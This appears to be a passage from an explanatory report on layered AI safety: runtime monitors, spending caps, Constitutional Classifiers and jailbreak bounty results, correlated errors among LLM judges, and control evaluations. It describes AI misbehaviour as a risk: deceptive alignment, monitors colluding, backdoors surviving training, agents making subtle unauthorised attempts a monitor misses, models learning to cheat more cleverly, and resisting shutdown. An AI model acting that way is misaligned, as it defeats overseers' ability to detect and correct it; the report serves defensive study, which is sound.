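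Sha calls software "simple" when little about it remains to be checked, so old software can qualify. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the same flight-control software, but it gave the aircraft two different controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and new, while the secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years and which engineers understood well.

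### The Simplex architecture

A sorting program can finish before anyone checks its answer, but an aircraft's controller has to act continuously, and often nobody can tell whether a particular command is right. Sha's solution is to check whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine. The system rejects a command if the aircraft might not recover from it, and otherwise carries it out, even if it is a poor one.

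The Simplex architecture does this with three parts. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller can take over, and a monitor decides between them. Engineers design the monitor in three steps:

1. They write down the limits that the machine must never exceed, such as a maximum engine speed. States within these limits are admissible.
2. Inside the admissible states, they find a recovery region. If the simple controller takes over anywhere in this region, it can keep the machine within its limits and bring it back to normal.
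3. They program the monitor to switch at the edge of the recovery region, which the machine reaches before it breaks any limit.

For many machines, engineers can calculate the recovery region as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the machine has state variables. If x is a list of those variables, measured from the normal state, the region is the set of states for which

xᵀPx < 1

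Engineers choose the matrix P so that this quantity always falls while the simple controller is running the machine. A machine that starts inside the ellipsoid therefore stays inside it. The calculation involves only the machine and the simple controller, so nobody has to understand the complex one.

The monitor has to switch early because machines have momentum. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 56 metres, to stop. If the monitor waits until the wall is 40 metres away, the car has broken no limit yet, but it will hit the wall at about 16 metres per second. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 3 metres between checks, so the margin has to include that distance too.

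*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor called three times over the radio. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the air force had begun to install less than two years earlier, levelled the wings and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

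Here the complex controller was a human pilot, and the fallback was a single manoeuvre. The safety system needed no information about why the pilot had stopped responding or where he had meant to fly. Hobbs and colleagues say this generally makes a safety mechanism easier to verify than the controller it guards. Engineers also do not have to repeat the verification when they change the controller.

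Sha lists three things that engineers must verify for the guarantee to hold: faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part always runs in time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. Hobbs and colleagues add that the mathematics describes a model of the machine, so the guarantee is void if the real machine behaves very differently. They also advise against using such a mechanism to justify a controller that nobody trusts.

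### A fallback that nobody has verified

Finding a provably safe fallback is difficult for machines that do not obey simple equations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed how to do without one. ("CPS" means cyber-physical systems, which are machines under computer control.) Their design always keeps a checked escape plan in storage:

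1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and continues with further commands to reach safety.
3. A decision module simulates the plan. If the machine would remain safe forever, the module stores the plan in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan is in storage, and the cycle repeats.

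Checking that a plan is safe forever is easier than it sounds, because the plan might end in a state that stays safe, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft circling on paths that never cross.

The safety theorem states that if the first plan is safe and the decision module accepts only safe plans, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The proof is by induction. The stored plan is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and what remains of a safe plan after one command is still safe. If the fallback controller produces nonsense, or the check takes too long, the machine keeps following the old plan.

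A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, but the machine would never do its job. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, which gives the conditions for the complex controller to keep full control: its commands must always leave a way to safety, the fallback must always find one if it exists, and the decision module must accept every safe plan.

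They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another across a circle. The fallback used neural networks that imitated a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the decision module set to require 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen. The check also interfered less than the original system. With four aircraft, both designs were safe, but the original sent them on needlessly long detours that kept them at least 5,342 feet apart.

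This design requires trust in the decision module and its model of the machine instead of in the fallback. Simulated aircraft are an easy test because their motion is computed from a model. When sensors are noisy or the wind is unpredictable, the module has to check every state the machine might reach. That took about two milliseconds for seven simple robots, but it may take too long for complicated machines.

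### Neural networks under guard

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used neural networks to control two real machines but treated the networks as untrustworthy. They ran each network in one virtual computer and the monitor, fallback and motor controls in another, so that a crash or intrusion in the first would not affect the second.

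The first machine was an upside-down pendulum that falls over unless its motor constantly corrects it. The monitor used the ellipsoid described above. It switched from the network to a standard controller when xᵀPx reached 1, and back only when xᵀPx had fallen below 0.1, which kept the system from switching rapidly between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control, and the standard controller restored the pendulum's balance.

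The second machine was a rover that drove along a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used distances from a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In another test, they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed wherever the walls were close, and the rover finished the course.

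These were demonstrations, with no measured failure rates. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the pendulum's had just 769 parameters. The guarantee also requires the monitor to predict the next state, because a single bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recovery region before the next check. Nesti and colleagues omitted this step because they lacked the time and computing power, though they never saw the pendulum leave the region this way in their experiments. The safety zones at the rover's sides were small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in the narrow corridor. The separation took a good deal of engineering, as the team had to divide processors, ports and sensors between two virtual computers.

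Similar checks can protect a system during reinforcement learning, when it may do something disastrous before learning not to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues put a "shield" between the learner and its environment. The shield either offers the learner only safe actions or replaces each unsafe action with a safe one. Software builds the shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The learner can explore freely within the rule, but the method works only if someone can write the rule.

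### Hard limits for language models

No one has written such a rule for everything a language model does. Whether an explanation of a chemical reaction is dangerous depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they will do next, and no equation describes how close a conversation is to causing harm. In Wassyng and colleagues' terms, the problem itself is complex, so no check can be both complete and simple. A fallback is easier to find, because the system can usually refuse or stop. But a refusal can also do harm, for instance to someone who urgently needs to know how to treat an overdose.

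Developers can instead choose a few very important conditions that are easy to check. A spending cap blocks any payment that would take an agent's total above a fixed sum. A permission list names the files and tools the agent may use. A computer without a network connection cannot send data over the internet, whatever the model on it does. Sha describes a medical equivalent, a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. No one can verify how a patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe even if the patient keeps pressing the button.

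As with the Simplex monitor, the designers of these limits do not have to predict what the model will do. A $500 daily spending cap limits the loss from bad purchases to that amount each day, whether the cause is a misunderstanding, a malicious email or the model's own scheme. Unlike a learned classifier, the cap does not become less reliable on unusual inputs.

Even a limit this simple can fail because of timing. Suppose ten copies of an agent share a budget of $1,000 and each tries to pay $900. If all ten check the balance before any payment registers, every check passes and together they spend $9,000. The software has to reserve the money before it approves a payment, just as a car's monitor has to allow for braking distance. Permissions that seem harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email can leak the records, even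 if it needs both permissions for its work.

Sha's question about recovery is useful here too. Someone who cannot judge an agent's edit to a document can still keep an earlier copy outside the agent's reach. The agent can then edit freely, while a person or a stricter check approves the actions that nobody can undo, such as paying a stranger or deleting the backups. Relying on recovery works poorly for a chatbot's answers, because a person cannot unread a dangerous one, so the check has to act before the answer is complete.

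### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues described in 2025, are a well-documented check of this kind. Developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and forbid. It might allow ordinary chemistry questions and forbid help with chemical weapons. A language model then writes many examples of each kind, in several languages and in the styles of known attacks. Anthropic trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model produces it and can stop it partway. If a new threat appears, developers can amend the list and retrain the classifiers.

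Sharma and colleagues tested the system on 10,000 model-generated attack prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and the classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%.

The researchers also offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an earlier version and found none, but that version refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. In a public trial of the improved version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure shows that the classifiers stop most attacks of familiar kinds, but it is little help in predicting what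 a persistent expert can do.

These classifiers are themselves language models, and nobody can prove that they will recognise every forbidden answer, so they are not simple in Sha's sense. Only the arrangement around them is simple, because they look for a short list of subjects and the fallback is to stop. This arrangement has the structure of Simplex but no verified monitor, so the evidence that it works has to come from testing.

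*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a cheaper successor. It judges the request and the answer together, since an answer may look harmless until one knows the question. It also works in two stages. The first stage is a probe, which reads the main model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

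score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation. A larger classifier examines the exchange only if the probe's score is high, and it uses that score as part of its evidence.

Anthropic reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing power the main model needs, about a fortieth of what running the larger classifier on every exchange would take. It wrongly refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with about 0.38% for the 2025 system. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. This result is not comparable with the earlier 4.4% success rate, because human testers make many exploratory attempts, while the earlier test used prepared prompts. Anthropic, which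 sells the model, produced all these results.

This arrangement saves computing power because the larger classifier examines only the few exchanges that the probe flags. If the larger classifier took half as much computing power as the main model and examined 2% of exchanges, it would add 1% to the total. The drawback is that when two monitors must agree before the system acts, an attack gets through if either one misses it. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the larger classifier misses 10% of those it sees, the system misses 11.8%. Developers can limit this by making the probe very sensitive, since its false alarms only trigger a check by the larger classifier.

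A probe is a very simple calculation, but its inputs are complex. It depends on the main model to represent a dangerous subject in a recognisable way, so an input that confuses the model may also confuse the probe. It therefore does not meet Sha's first condition, that faults in the complex part must be unable to corrupt the check. Supporters can reply that a model can hardly write useful instructions for a weapon without representing the subject internally, which makes the probe harder to deceive than a filter that checks only the text. This argument is plausible and fits the tests so far, but it has not been proved.

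### Does a simple check miss too much?

Critics object that simple checks catch only crude failures, while the harm to worry about from a capable model is subtle. In the loan experiment in the last section, the model hid nationality in its tone and never triggered the monitor. An agent that plants a security flaw in a program may likewise edit only files it has permission to change, spend no money and write nothing that a weapons filter would flag.

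Defenders of simple checks reply that the checks only need to limit how bad outcomes can get. The ground-collision system would let a pilot fly to the wrong airport, but it prevents one kind of disaster, and other layers can deal with the rest. A check designed to judge everything would be as hard to verify as the model itself. It would also cause more false alarms, and people tend to switch off safety devices that annoy them.

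The reply is convincing where the worst outcome depends on something a check can measure, such as altitude, money or access to a machine. Even then, the check may limit harm less than it seems to. An agent that wastes $500 every day can stay within its daily cap and still lose $182,500 in a year, so someone also has to look at the running total. Similarly, a list of forbidden weapons covers only the disasters that the people who wrote it thought of.

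A simple check misses severe harms that have no simple sign, such as a hidden flaw in software that a hospital depends on, or a slight bias in safety research that others will rely on. Detecting these takes a reviewer who understands the work about as well as the system that did it. If the reviewer is another AI model, it may well have learned from similar data and share the first model's blind spots.

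## Do today's AI safety measures fail together?

Many of today's AI safety measures probably do fail together, though the evidence is indirect. The alignment techniques that take the fewest resources depend on the same training pipeline and share most of its weaknesses, and language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Extra layers built from such models still catch some of what a single model misses, but far less than they would if the models failed independently.

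### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which conditions could defeat several alignment techniques at once. They define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Some failure modes affect only one kind of technique. For instance, debate between AI systems fails as a safety measure if people are as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths. Dung and Mai focus on general failure modes, which can affect many techniques and so are a greater threat to defence in depth.

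They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback is the reinforcement learning described earlier, with a reward model trained on people's judgements.
- AI feedback replaces some or all of those people with a model that follows written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a capable model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up better than the supervisor.
- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
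- In representation engineering, researchers find patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and then strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions but pursue no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification is the cycle of amplification and distillation described earlier, here with a person dividing each task among weaker AI systems.

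They compared these techniques against seven failure modes:

- Safety tax: developers cannot or will not accept what the technique costs.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve very suddenly.
- Early deception: a model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
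- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: good behaviour in training turns into harmful behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the technique has that failure mode, and a question mark means they find it unclear.

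| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
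| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three rows are almost identical. Human feedback escapes collusion only because people, not AI systems, supply the judgements.

These three techniques are easy to adopt because they fit into the usual training pipeline, but this also makes them fail in similar ways. A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, so one that had already become deceptive by then could pretend to comply throughout later training. Emergent misalignment seems to come from "evil" personas that a model picks up in pretraining, and later feedback does not reliably remove them. All three techniques also need a person or a model that can recognise a good answer.

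Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these problems by changing how a model gets its abilities. Scientist AI would not be an agent, and Dung and Mai argue that only an agent can be deceptively aligned. In iterated amplification, a person influences which skills the model learns by deciding how to divide up each task. But a Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, and having people divide up every task is very expensive. Competing companies therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the techniques that would fail differently from the ones they already use.

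Dung and Mai recommend favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, often even when other techniques are more reliable on their own. They think debate and representation engineering would make a good pair, if the two prove compatible. They would like publicly funded projects to pursue the expensive techniques. They also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve so that, for example, if models began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes this less likely.

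Dung and Mai also warn that not all of these techniques can be combined. Those that suit the usual pipeline combine easily, whereas debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together. Even combining compatible techniques may not be enough. They cite an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on a model with a bad behaviour that appeared only in response to a particular trigger. Human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove it.

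### How far to trust the table

All 49 entries in the table are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. Some entries also contradict the paper's text. Dung and Mai write that representation engineering is prone to early deception but not to the four problems they attribute to debate. One of those four is dangerous generalisation, which the table marks as a failure mode of both techniques. Together, the two techniques still cover most of the failure modes in the table, but not dangerous generalisation, which six of the seven techniques share.

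The entries for iterated amplification matter more. In the table, neither deception nor collusion is a failure mode of this technique, but according to the text, systems built this way may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes, only one fewer than human feedback, and the contrast between cheap and costly techniques is much weaker. The text also describes capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. The published version, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), has the same table and wording.

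Even a consistent table would not show how strongly the techniques' failures are correlated. Suppose two techniques each fail 5% of the time, only under a condition that affects both, and independently of each other when that condition holds. If the condition holds 10% of the time, each technique fails half the time when it holds, so both fail together 2.5% of the time. This is ten times the rate for fully independent techniques. If the condition always holds, both fail together only 0.25% of the time, the same as fully independent techniques. The table entries would be the same in both cases. Two techniques that share no failure mode in the table could also fail together for a reason that is not among the seven.

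Dung and Mai also deliberately leave out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance controls, though they consider these promising parts of defence in depth. Nearly everything in the table is therefore fault prevention, so a developer cannot use it to judge whether a monitor would miss the same faults that training failed to prevent. Measurements of language models are more useful for that question, because many monitors are language models too.

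### How often do models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used two public datasets. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford project that compares models, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

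When two models both missed a HELM question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

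Two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face questions. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models did. As models get more accurate, their mistakes therefore seem to become more alike.

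The questions themselves may partly explain this. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and capable models may all choose the most plausible one. An error in the answer key would also make two models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. Such errors should account for a larger share of the apparent mistakes of very accurate models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure designed to correct for accuracy:

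similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2²/3 of the questions, or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.147/0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives every option, so two models that differ only when their top options are almost equally likely still count as similar.

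They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes, and this was also true within individual subjects. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, which are the kind most people use.

### When one model judges another

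Shared mistakes matter for oversight because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and its judge gets 60 of those wrong too. If the judge marks by its own answers, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 60 questions, it accepts 36 wrong answers. If they instead chose wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match about a third of the time, and the judge would accept 20. Kim and colleagues saw this effect in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

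Goel and colleagues tested judging more directly. They took 8,707 difficult questions and asked 39 models to answer each one twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the written answers without seeing the correct ones.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, though much of that reflected accuracy. With accuracy held constant, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the similarity between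 models would provide, but Goel and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do that without harming the models' abilities.

Similarity also affects what a model can learn from its overseer, because the overseer can correct mistakes it does not share. Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on the labels of a weaker one in 12 pairings across 15 tasks. The stronger model gained more on tasks where the two had differed more before training, even after allowing for the gap in their accuracy.

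### Nine judges worth two

Developers often try to correct a judge's blind spots by adding more judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven companies. The judges had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

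effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge clearly beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

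Many of the items were ambiguous, so the minority view wasn't necessarily a mistake. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss with ten openly available models that judged which of two answers was better. Their average correlation was lower, at 0.21, and together they were worth 3.5 independent judges.

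The pattern also appears outside these tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is only rough.

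Majority votes may make layers look less useful than they are. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a lone correct answer would lose a majority vote. A safety system can instead treat any disagreement as an alarm. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 items, while the whole panel was unanimously wrong on about 29. If a reliable person had checked every item on which the judges disagreed, few errors would have got through, but that person would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items.

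### Why pairs of models do not tell the whole story

If any layer of a system can stop an accident, the system's safety depends on how often all the layers fail on the same demand. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that correlations between pairs of layers cannot determine this rate. For example, suppose that three monitors each miss half of all attacks and that every pair misses a quarter of them together, as independent monitors would. All three could miss a quarter of the attacks together, or they could never all miss the same one.

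Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), whereas the most detailed estimate from pairwise correlations was 2.3%. When Chen drew smaller groups from the same models, the gap between the actual rate and a simpler pairwise estimate grew with the size of the group. This would be expected if almost every model fails on a few of the problems, which then act like the shared causes in the beta-factor model. With only 17 such failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%.

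The form of the questions also made a large difference. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model always chose the right option when the questions were multiple choice. When the same questions had no options, every model failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. In a large group, someone is likely to guess the right option by luck. Kim and Goel and their colleagues mostly used multiple-choice questions, so their results may say little about how often many models fail together on open-ended work. (Five AI judges marked the answers without options, however, and may have shared some mistakes of their own.)

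### What makes two layers different?

Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different companies. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Using only the best judge from each company lowered the panel's worth to 1.9 votes, because the best judges made mistakes on the same difficult items.

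Retraining one model with a different random seed probably helps even less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Separate pretraining helped the reward-model ensembles discussed earlier but did not remove the mistakes that all their members shared. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that a different network architecture may not be enough either.

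Different instructions do not seem to help much. Kohli reworded the judges' prompt and reversed the order of the answers, with almost no effect on the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Making a model express its work in a different form is more promising. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same formal language were both wrong, they contained the same error 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. When the two were in different languages, this fell to 21.9% and 5.7%.

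Training data could make a bigger difference if developers chose it for that purpose. Most large models learn from much the same public text, which may be one reason they share mistakes. A developer could remove dangerous biology from the main model's training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and leave it in the monitor's. The monitor could then recognise material that the main model had never learned to produce. Training two models on slightly different samples of the same text would achieve much less.

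Layers can also differ in the information they receive. Two monitors that read an agent's account of its work can both be misled by the same false sentence. A monitor that sees only the files the agent changed cannot be misled by that sentence, even if it runs on the same model and has the same gaps in knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* likewise concludes that better individual models, or answers tied to reliable sources, would improve reliability more than a larger vote.

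Safety measures probably differ most when they use different kinds of mechanism. A spending cap does not interpret text, so it cannot misunderstand a request in the same way as a language model. Human reviewers bring another kind of judgement. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of items, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, this estimate measures how much people differ from one another, not whether they catch what the models miss. None of these studies measured how often a model's training, its monitor and a hard limit all fail on the same harmful action.

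To find out whether safety measures fail together, developers would have to record which layers failed on each test case. Goel and colleagues ask developers to publish benchmark results question by question so that others can compare failures. Safety tests need the same detail, though developers may have to keep some of it private to avoid helping attackers.

Even very different layers can fail from a common cause outside the models. In 2026, for example, several AI developers reported failures in tests they had run through the same contractor. Using a monitor from another company does not protect against a mistake by a contractor that both companies use.

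## How should prevention and tolerance be combined?

Developers can combine prevention and tolerance by taking the layers in order and estimating what share of the faults that reach each layer get past it. They should then direct further effort wherever it would most reduce the share that gets past every layer. The chemical industry routinely uses a method for this, which developers can adapt to AI if they allow for layers that fail together. People still disagree about how much to rely on tolerance, because nobody can yet prove that training has removed a fault.

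### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants have used layer-of-protection analysis since the 1990s. They pick one way in which an accident could begin, such as a stuck valve, and estimate how often it happens. Then they multiply by the chance that each later layer fails:

accident rate = how often the hazard arises × P(layer 1 fails) × P(layer 2 fails, given that layer 1 has failed) × …

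If the result is above a target the company has already set, the company strengthens a layer or adds one. The estimates are rough, often only to the nearest power of ten, but that is enough to show a hundredfold shortfall in a plant's protection.

Suppose the device controlling the level in a fuel tank fails once in ten years. An operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If the target is once in 100,000 years, the engineers need another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

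The engineers may count a layer only if it would still work after the initial event and the failure of the other layers. If the alarm reads the same gauge as the level control, a stuck gauge disables both. The engineers then do not count the alarm, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years. Something like this happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling, so the alarms that relied on it did not sound. A separate high-level switch also failed, because the staff had not understood that it needed a padlock to hold a lever in position. Petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded.

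Few AI safety measures would pass the chemical engineers' test of independence, so a developer who counted only the layers that passed might have no failure rates to multiply. The practical alternative is to keep all the layers and estimate each one's failure rate given that the earlier layers have failed.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an AI agent for office work. All the figures here are invented. After safety training, the agent still attempts something unauthorised in 100 of every million tasks. A monitor misses 5% of these attempts, and containment fails on 2% of those the monitor misses:

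100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 accidents per million tasks

At ten million tasks a day, that is one accident a day. The company measured the monitor's 5% miss rate in tests on an earlier version of the agent, before safety training. That version made 1,000 unauthorised attempts per million tasks, of which 900 were crude and 100 were subtle. The monitor caught all the crude attempts but missed half of the subtle ones, which is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

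Safety training then removed the 900 crude attempts and left the subtle ones. The monitor still misses half of those, so the true figure is

100 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 1 accident per million tasks

| | Attempts per million tasks | Attempts the monitor misses | Accidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 1,000 | 50 | 1 |
| After training, as the company estimates | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |
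| After training, in fact | 100 | 50 | 1 |

The training removed 90% of the attempts but prevented no accidents, because the monitor would have caught every attempt that training removed. If the monitor broke down, the training would reduce accidents from 20 per million tasks to 2.

The company would struggle to notice its mistake. The monitor's correct alerts fall from 950 per million tasks to 50, which looks like success. If the company still believes that the monitor misses 5% of attempts, it will conclude that about 3 got through, when 50 did. Reviewers reading unflagged tasks at random would have to read about 60,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one missed attempt.

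Training that prevents more faults can also make a later layer worse, even if nobody changes that layer. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand, which produces about 1,000 false alarms per million tasks. Before training, roughly half of all alerts are real. After training, only about one in 21 is, and reviewers may begin to dismiss alerts without looking closely.

### Testing a layer on the faults that reach it

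To avoid the company's mistake, a developer has to test each layer on cases that have already defeated the earlier layers, and repeat the tests whenever an earlier layer changes. In the example, this means collecting attempts by the trained agent and measuring how many the monitor misses. The 2% failure rate for containment also has to be measured again, using the attempts that the monitor missed. If the attempts that get past the monitor are also the most skilful, containment might fail on 10% of them, and the accident rate would be 5 per million.

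A well-trained model may attempt harm too rarely to test the other layers of defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, describes a control evaluation that addresses this problem. A red team, whose job is to attack the company's own safeguards, prompts or fine-tunes the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm. The developer then measures how often the model succeeds with the other layers in place.

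This gives the later layers many attempts to catch, but the red team decides what those attempts look like. If most of them are crude, the red team will repeat the error in the example. Shah and his co-authors point out that a model is likely to behave well in situations that were common in training, since training rewarded it for doing so. A monitor therefore has to be most reliable in rare and unfamiliar situations, and a test set of typical tasks does little to measure its reliability there.

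### Keeping some checks out of training

If developers respond to the 50 missed attempts by improving the monitor and then training the agent until the monitor stops raising alerts, the agent can learn to satisfy the monitor and go on misbehaving. According to a summary of lectures by Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

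The alerts stop either way, so the developer cannot tell from them which has happened. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model with different techniques from those used to train it. For example, if researchers plan to examine a model's internal activations after training, it may be wise to keep that tool out of the system that gives the rewards. They see less need to separate the checks made before release from the monitors used afterwards, because neither directly trains the model.

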